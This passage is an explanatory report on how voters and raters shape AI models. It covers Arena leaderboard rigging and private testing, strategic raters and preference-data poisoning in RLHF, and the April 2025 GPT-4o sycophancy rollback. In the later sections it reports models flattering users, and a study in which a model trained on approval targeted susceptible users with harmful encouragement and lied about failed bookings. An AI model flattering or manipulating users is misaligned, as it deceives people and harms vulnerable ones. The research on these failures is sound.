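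Removing a whole model had a much larger effect. Taking out the most influential model and all its battles, about 6% of the votes, changed the rank of 28 other models. One moved ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models. Arena regularly retires models, so this is another way the company's decisions can affect the ranking more than any individual voter does.

### Style control

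Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, even if its content is no better. Arena's style control tries to remove this effect from the scores. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it replaces the difference between two models' scores with

s_A − s_B + b × (difference in style)

For length, the difference in style is how much longer A's answer is than B's. The calculation estimates b and the scores together from all the votes. Suppose A and B each win half their battles against each other, but A always writes longer answers, and across the site that much extra length is worth 30 points. Style control then places A 30 points below B.

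This correction is an editorial decision about which reasons for a vote should count. It limits how much a model can gain from a particular preference, even if every voter shares it, without reducing anyone's number of votes. It makes the ranking more accurate if people like long answers only because they look thorough, but it discards valid information if they find the extra detail useful.

Style control doesn't prevent rigging. Min and colleagues repeated their simulation on a leaderboard that controlled for length, and their models still rose by about four places on average. One of them, Vicuna-7B, gained 6 to 13 places, compared with 4 to 9 without the length control.

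Arena has since made similar corrections for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula and began counting these votes in May. These corrections let Arena use more of the crowd's judgments, which makes the rankings settle faster.

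In July, Arena also dropped all votes cast before 1 July for one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards, without giving a reason in its changelog. The same month, it launched a leaderboard that adjusts public preferences to account for factual accuracy.

Newer rankings depend less on votes. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, scores AI agents partly on what happens during their work, such as whether a user has to correct them. This reduces how much a brigade can change by voting, but the company has to define what counts as a failure. In October it changed how it scores command-line mistakes, using an AI judge to detect them, and many models' scores shifted.

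### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A developer can also gain an advantage without dishonest votes. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies tested many private versions of their models on Arena and could choose which results to make public. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest of many scores selects for luck as well as quality. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested 27 identical models this way, the highest score would on average be about 22 points too high. Another 9,000 votes on the released model would reduce that error to about 2 points.

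Arena relied on this second effect in its reply. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes arrived. It added that the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena also said it published scores only for models that became public, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

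The programmer Simon Willison found Arena's initial response disappointing because it didn't address part of the criticism. A developer can see all the private scores before deciding which version to release, so publishing only the released model's score doesn't prevent selection. Arena is right that some of the gain is real, since the versions usually differ and the best scorer is probably better than average. But with 50 models within 50 points, as in May 2026, even a temporary 11-point gain could move a new model up around ten places during the weeks when it gets the most attention.

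Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. The current policy applies a preliminary label to any model tested anonymously, but it doesn't set a fixed number of new votes for removing the label.

Singh and colleagues also criticised Arena for showing some companies' models more often than others. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the highest rates were above 34%, for models from Google and OpenAI. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models", but the current version omits that example.

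Reweighting can correct the scores for unequal exposure, but a model that appears more often still gets a more precise score. Arena also shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues argued that training on such data could raise a model's score considerably. Arena objected that the 112% gain they reported came from a separate test with 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

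According to The Decoder, the study also found that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation, and that open models were affected more than others. Arena disputed the paper's count of open models, saying it left out major families such as Llama and Gemma. But Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and now keeps a public list of them.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows and that large companies test more because they build more. The policy still sets no fixed limit per company. Such a limit would reduce the advantage of testing many versions, but developers would also learn less from voters about which version to release.

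## Paid rater pools in training from human feedback

Developers use the choices of paid raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write the kind of reply that raters preferred. These choices can therefore change the model itself, whereas a vote on Arena changes its place in a ranking.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The language model first writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any reply a score r. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, on a different scale from Arena's:

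P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy. The developer adjusts it to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

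The divergence measures how far the policy's replies have moved from those of the original model. Without this term, the policy could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*).

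Raters influence the reward model when the developer fits it to their labels. As on Arena, the formula limits the effect of a single label but not how many labels one person supplies. If five people share 10,000 comparisons equally, each provides a fifth of the data. The usual method also pools all the labels anonymously, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), so the calculation contains no per-rater cap.

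A label also affects the scores of replies that nobody rated. Arena keeps a separate score for each model, whereas a reward model computes a score from the text of each reply. If raters favour long answers about cooking, long answers about tax law may score higher too. Training then steers the policy toward replies that score well, so a slight bias in the labels can become a consistent pattern in its replies.

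### How developers limit their raters

Since the calculation has no cap, developers limit raters' influence mainly through hiring, instructions and checks. Outsiders know little about these practices. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture for an online course on RLHF, Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of training a modern model after its initial stage. Contracts with data suppliers often forbid the buyer to release the data. Very few developers publish human preference data and explain how they collected it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, the latest from 2025, as the best examples.

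According to Lambert, a typical contract costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in several batches. The buyer throws out much of the first batch because the two sides are still working out what they want. Some of the discarded labels were presumably sound judgments made under instructions that later changed.

Buyer and supplier also agree on detailed written guidelines, which people outside the laboratory usually don't see. One of the first public examples was OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions included pages of guidance on ranking replies by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. OpenAI later deleted the document, but Lambert recovered a copy. Guidelines limit even honest raters' influence, because the developer asks raters to apply its standards instead of their own. Outsiders can't check how well the finished model reflects those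 standards, since they see neither the labels nor most of the guidelines.

The supplier can check raters with test questions that have known answers, often called golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that a good golden question has a highly certain answer and looks like the ordinary questions around it. They model a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass. In a conventional statistical test, the chance of error falls exponentially as the company checks more answers. When raters choose their effort with the test in mind, the corresponding rate is only about 1/√(n log n) for n checked answers, so halving the error takes nearly four times as many checks.

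*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two further checks. The company can have experts label some of the same comparisons, or it can show raters a comparison they have already judged and see whether they choose the same reply. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimate that using the second check on 5% of a 10,000-item task would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

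These checks work best against carelessness. A rater who wanted to make a model more sympathetic to a political cause could still answer every golden question correctly, because questions with indisputable answers are unlikely to involve that cause. Expert reviewers could catch the rater if they looked at the right comparisons, but on a contested subject, their disagreement with the rater wouldn't show who was right.

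### What one strategic rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to steer the model. Each of k raters values a reply by a weighted sum of its traits, such as detail or warmth. The developer can measure the traits but doesn't know the weights. Each rater labels n comparisons chosen by the developer, and the labels are random, following the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater labels as if they had different weights. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average value to the k raters, whom the paper treats as representative of the population.

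One of the paper's examples has two raters, one who values only detail and one who values only warmth. Reply A has 0.5 units of each trait, and reply B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. A is worth 0.5 to both raters. B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so A has the higher average. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the reported weights on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

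This trick works on a method that estimates each person's weights and maximises the average. It also works on MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect whichever rater is worst off, because a rater can pretend to be badly off.

A strategic rater can harm the others far more than they themselves benefit. In a second example, every rater but one cares only about accuracy, the remaining rater cares only about wordplay, and nobody cares about rhyme. Reply A is highly accurate, while reply B is inaccurate and full of rhyme, with a trace of wordplay. If everyone is honest, A wins easily. The lone rater instead claims to care only about rhyme, with the largest weight the method accepts, which in this example equals everybody else's combined weight on accuracy. B then wins narrowly, so the lone rater gains a trace of wordplay while the others lose the accuracy they wanted. Because the trace can be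 as small as one likes, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

The example depends on how large a weight one person may report. If the limit were the weight an honest rater places on accuracy, one person's preference for rhyme could not outweigh the accuracy votes of two or more others. In practice, raters can't enter a weight and can only choose between replies, so a rater exaggerates how much they care about a trait by more consistently choosing the reply with more of it. When two replies differ by one unit of a trait and are otherwise equal, a rater with a weight of 0.6 picks the one with more of it 65% of the time. Someone imitating a weight of 2.6 would pick it 93% of the time. A method that estimates each person's weights gives the more consistent rater more influence.

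### Why truthfulness can cost a factor of k

Making the method strategyproof would remove the incentive to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it can lead to a policy far worse than the best one. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case produce a policy worth at most 1/k as much as the best policy, which is 20% with five raters and 0.1% with a thousand. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even if the developer knows the reported preferences exactly.

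The proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as a possible reply. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that a strategyproof method must either always pick one fixed rater's favorite reply or only ever choose between the same two replies. A method that uses chance can also mix such rules. Suppose the method always picks the favorite of the first of five raters, who values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99. The other four value A at roughly nothing and B at 1. The method picks A, which has an average value of about 0.2, although B averages almost 1. A method restricted to two fixed replies fails whenever everyone considers both of them worthless.

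The loss that Kleine Buening and colleagues describe is a worst case, and typical raters disagree in less extreme ways. The bound is also close to the truth in the simple case where the developer picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, and if no reply has a negative value to anyone, each rater gets at least 1/k of what the best policy would have given them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can deliver the average results of this lottery. Few developers would want it, though, because it gives up most of the benefit of compromise.

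### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kinds of problem their method has to handle. Their Pessimistic Median of MLEs has four steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights separately from that rater's choices. The estimate is the set of weights that makes those choices most probable, or maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
2. It draws a region of plausible weights around each estimate, which is smaller for raters with more data.
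3. For each trait, it takes the median weight across the raters, and it does this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. It values each possible policy by the least favourable of these medians and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

Exaggerating has little effect on the medians, just as when people score a model from 0 to 100. Suppose five raters' weights on detail are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both the mean and the median are 0.4. If the last rater reports 2.6 instead of 0.6, the mean doubles to 0.8 but the median stays at 0.4.

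Suppose a reply has one more unit of detail than its rival but is 0.55 points worse in other respects. Only the last rater prefers it. The reply loses at a mean weight of 0.4 and wins at 0.8. With the median weight, it loses in both cases.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer must estimate the weights from noisy choices. A rater who slightly likes a trait might be estimated to dislike it, and could guard against this by exaggerating the preference. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring slowly growing factors, where d is the number of traits, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover what the policy might do. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater therefore halves the possible gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the remaining incentive is harmless in their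 setting, since a rater's best strategy never misstates whether they like or dislike a trait.

If raters are honest, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again leaving out slowly growing factors and the measure of coverage. The first term comes from using the median where the goal was the mean. The second comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while hiring ten times as many people, the developer would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them. The factor of k stays in the bound even when all the raters have identical preferences, although nobody then has anything to gain by lying.

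All of this assumes that a policy can set each trait independently, but real replies often can't be both thorough and brief. Suppose three raters compare the earlier replies A and B, and their weights on detail and warmth are (1, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 1). The medians are 0.7 and 0.4, so A wins by 0.55 to 0.525. If the first rater claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0.3 and B wins by 0.525 to 0.5. The first rater gains from this lie, because B is worth 0.75 to them and A only 0.7.

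The method also requires a record of which rater supplied each label, and enough labels from each rater to estimate every weight. The paper supports the method with proofs but reports no experiments, so nobody has shown how it would perform on a language model, whose useful traits can't be listed in advance.

### Minorities with strong preferences

A rater can also give a weight of 2.6 sincerely. Suppose one of five raters is blind and needs a chatbot to describe charts in words, and the other four find the descriptions slightly tedious. If all five answer honestly, the weights on this trait are 2.6 for the blind rater and −0.1 for each of the others.

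| Reported weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 2.6 | 0.44 | −0.1 |

Each unit of description lowers the four sighted raters' scores by a total of 0.4 points and raises the blind rater's score by 2.6. The descriptions are therefore kept under the mean but dropped under the median. The calculation can't distinguish the blind rater from the one who exaggerated, since both reported 2.6.

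Hiring more people wouldn't help, because with 400 sighted and 100 blind raters in the same positions, the mean is still 0.44 and the median still −0.1. This also limits the claim that the method approaches the best policy as the number of raters grows. The proof relies on the median moving towards the mean in a large group, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if a minority cares much more than everyone else.

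Wojtowicz and colleagues examine another strategyproof rule, which holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which option each person prefers. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating because the vote ignores how strongly they feel, but that also means the blind rater loses four to one. Letting a randomly chosen rater decide would produce the blind rater's preferred option a fifth of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive policies that maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. These could protect the blind rater, but they depend on how strongly people say they feel, which again gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

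*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to reflect groups in proportion to their size, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting without removing the gain altogether. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary RLHF also gave minority groups too little weight, so a developer who rejected the median wouldn't automatically treat the blind rater better.

### Flipped labels and robust training

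Strategic raters want a model that suits them, but data poisoning research considers attackers who want to damage a model or plant a particular behaviour in it, and who may not care about their own ratings. *SAFER* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers manipulated models by corrupting just 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is 300 to 500 labels, which one busy rater could supply. But the researchers chose the labels or wrote the examples for maximum effect, while a paid rater sees only the comparisons the supplier assigns.

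Yang and colleagues propose a defence for DPO that doesn't try to identify the dishonest labels. In a simplified model, they can calculate in advance how much swapping the winner and loser of each comparison would alter training. The effect is large when the two replies are very different, and it is the same whichever reply the rater chose, so an attacker can't disguise it. If the developer expects at most K false labels, the method removes the K comparisons with the largest potential effect. A gentler version keeps all the comparisons but caps each label's influence by giving less weight to those with the largest potential effect.

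Yang and colleagues divide the remaining error into two parts, the effect of false labels that survive and the bias from discarding honest ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, up to ten of them false. The ten most powerful comparisons have an effect of 1 each and the rest at most 0.5. With no defence, the false labels can shift the average training signal by up to 10/1,000, or 0.010. Removing the ten most powerful comparisons limits the shift from surviving false labels to 0.005. But removing ten honest comparisons could itself shift the signal by up to 0.015, according to the paper's general bound.

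The defence is therefore worthwhile only if the discarded comparisons resemble the remaining ones, in which case the bias is much smaller than the bound. The model may also learn most from comparisons between very different replies. In experiments on three public preference datasets, removing the most powerful comparisons helped most when the attack was concentrated on them. The main analysis covers simple policies whose behaviour depends on a fixed list of features, and the tests beyond that used only small models. The developer must also guess K, just as the designer of an Influence Limiter must guess the number of fake accounts.

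Other methods detect labels that are probably wrong. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa et al. (2025) applied one to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human preferences. They found many apparent mislabels, and removing them significantly improved the results of several training methods, so much of what the filter discarded was probably noise.

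### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, one person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, the maximum for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

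Those are extreme cases. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 paid raters scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the full group. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

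The detailed results show a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the group changed the full group's verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure may combine the two counts, which total 28, or 18.7%. The dataset also makes reversals likely. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose borderline prompts for *PluriHarms*, with 64% of them at the three middle levels of an 11-point harm scale. When opinion is almost evenly split, a different panel of five will often reach a different verdict.

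The more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average, so the filter removes more than random error. If people had been guessing around a shared opinion, the two halves would have had similar averages. A developer who kept only the consistent half would train a model that treated more borderline requests as dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistent labels make models more permissive, but the result would look the same if the filter had removed people with more permissive views.

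The measure of consistency makes this difficult to settle. For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than asking anyone the same question twice. They then checked how much each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's scores. But the prompts in PluriHarms are designed to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for methods therefore counts as less consistent than one who gives every question about self-harm a 90, though the first rater may have read the prompts more carefully.

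Li and colleagues use the same data but treat disagreement as information. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, so most of the disagreement has other causes. But safety models predicted harm scores significantly better when Li and colleagues adapted them to individual raters, so the differences can hardly all be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so their filter probably doesn't remove any one demographic group, though it can still remove a point of view.

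The repeated questions are better evidence of noise than the reversed verdicts. A developer can learn almost nothing about how to answer greetings from three different scores for one greeting, so discarding them loses little. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which group was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way produces better reward models.

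### How well documented manipulation is

None of these papers documents a paid rater deliberately steering a commercial model. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse strategic raters mathematically, and the poisoning researchers corrupt their own data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers among the possible problems. *How Humans Help LLMs* models the relationship between a company and its raters, where the risk is that raters make little effort because they can earn the same pay for less work.

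Paid raters also have weaker reasons to cheat than a brigade does. They usually can't choose which comparisons they judge, may not know which product the labels will train, and could lose the job if a check catches them. But laboratories keep their labels private, so outsiders couldn't find a campaign in the data the way journalists found coordinated accounts on Community Notes. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

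If somebody did try, a consistency check might help them, because a filter that keeps the more consistent raters could discard an honest rater and keep the manipulator. Take again two replies that differ by one unit of a trait, and suppose a rater judges the pair twice, afresh each time. An honest rater with a mild preference, a weight of 0.6, would make the same choice both times in 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A manipulator imitating a weight of 2.6 would do so in 87% of cases.

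## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: user ratings against expert testers

Unlike paid raters, who follow a developer's guidelines, chatbot users press thumbs up or thumbs down for their own reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or praises users even if they are wrong. There is no sign that anyone organised the ratings or rated dishonestly.

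### What changed in training

OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published three days later, explains that several reward signals score the model's replies during training. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

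The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

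Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put more of the blame on user approval. Their New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the teams who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on user preferences, gathered from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on Arena, where votes also reflect taste in style. Some employees warned that relying too much on user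 preferences could make the model unsafe.

### How a small weight can reverse a preference

OpenAI has not published its weights, but a sum of two signals shows how the balance can tip:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval

Here w is the weight on user approval, the share of ratings that are thumbs up. Suppose a user believes a planned café will break even in three months, but their own figures imply two years. One reply points out the mistake. The other praises the plan and agrees with the three-month estimate, but is otherwise useful, so the main signal scores it only slightly lower.

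| Reply | Main score | Approval | Reward at w = 0.1 | Reward at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.780 |

The correction scores 0.05 higher on the main score and 0.30 lower on approval, so the ranking reverses once w, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. Every user in the example rated honestly, but collecting more ratings wouldn't help because users share a liking for praise.

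Training then magnifies the difference. The objective used in training from human feedback balances reward against divergence from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose these two replies are the only ones possible, the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and β is 0.01. Training then reduces agreement to about 5% if w is 0.1, but raises it to about 65% if w is 0.2.

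The weight therefore limits the crowd's influence on the model's behavior less than it seems to. At w = 0.2, approval can add at most 0.2 to a reply's reward, but a difference of 0.02 is enough to change what the model usually does.

### Tests, trials and the release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, in which a model answers fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

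Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI had picked a handful of candidate versions for their scores on intelligence and safety, then tested them with users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return daily.

Some of the expert testers, however, thought HH felt slightly off. These specialists know OpenAI's guidelines well and spend time talking to each new model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says their concern was mainly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

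OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and what it called the testers' subjective flags. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

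The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases can't establish how much the ratings contributed, and OpenAI maintains that the chatbot's role in causing such crises is unsettled.

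### The cap missing from each judgment

Users influenced the update twice. Their ratings shaped the model during training, and then a different group's reactions helped decide whether to release it.

OpenAI describes no limit on how far training on user approval could pull the model away from the behaviour that its primary signal favoured. A per-rater cap would not have provided one, because the average rating would still have favoured praise even if every user had rated exactly one reply. The missing limit was a cap on the total change in the model's behaviour, such as a rule that training on approval must not make the model agree with false claims more often.

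Nothing in the release decision stopped a good trial result from overriding the experts. A total cap on users' influence over a yes-or-no decision would give the testers a veto, however much users liked the update. But the veto would also block good updates whenever the testers were mistaken, and "slightly off" is a vague reason to discard months of work.

The trial was also a poor check on the training because both measured whether users liked the replies. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. Choosing the most popular of several candidates selects for approval a third time. Only the testers judged the replies by a different standard and noticed something wrong.

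### Why ratings favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. If training changes the original model only slightly, sycophancy rises if and only if replies that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it.

A reward model fits the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to another, so a few strongly preferred corrections can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement. Suppose an agreeing reply beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60% of the time but beats the tenth only 1% of the time. It wins most comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so training would favour correction.

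To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated many new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These were not OpenAI's reward models, so the problem is not limited to ChatGPT's ratings.

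Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to rewarding sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts. Including users with opposing views doesn't solve the problem, since each side can reward agreement with itself. Bridging is also hard to apply, because it needs people who disagree to rate the same item, and normally only one user sees each reply.

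The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer penalizes replies that endorse a false belief just enough to keep agreement at its original rate. In the café example with w at 0.2, a penalty of 0.02 would hold agreement at 20% instead of letting it rise to 65%. This completely caps the ratings' influence on one behaviour while still letting them influence everything else. But the developer must reliably detect such agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their beliefs, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

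### Susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model on user approval can harm a small group without affecting the average. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-style ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again, and susceptible users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

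A chatbot writes a separate reply for each user, so the majority's ratings don't offset those of the susceptible 2%, whereas they easily would in a vote on one shared score. A median or a per-rater cap therefore offers little protection. Average satisfaction in a trial could even rise slightly, because the susceptible users are pleased as well. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before.

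Two defences helped only partly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data had little effect. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in a travel-booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

The simulated users were AI models, so these experiments don't show how often real people reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of people do.

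### What OpenAI changed and disclosed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgments even when A/B results looked good. This would give testers much of the veto they had lacked. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily in training.

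To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI still used user preferences as one of the signals for training the router that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question.

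OpenAI has said less about how much user feedback now counts. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), also from August, says that the company "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It adds that OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, a measure that had favoured HH.

By December, commercial pressure favored relying more on user feedback. Schechner and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should lead the Arena ranking. The April approach had raised daily use substantially, and Altman reportedly believed the company had dealt with the approach's worst effects. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with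 expert review. None of these statements specifies a weight, so outsiders can't tell whether user ratings count for more or less than in April 2025.

### What users notice that experts miss

Removing user ratings altogether would discard useful information. A few specialists cannot try everything that users ask of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also exposed the April failure within two days of the release, which had passed the offline tests.

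Developers can use complaints to help choose which conversations to examine without letting them directly determine the reward. In May 2026 OpenAI tested a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in them, by OpenAI's count. A separate fact check determines whether a reply was wrong, so a user who flags a correct answer out of annoyance has little effect on the result.

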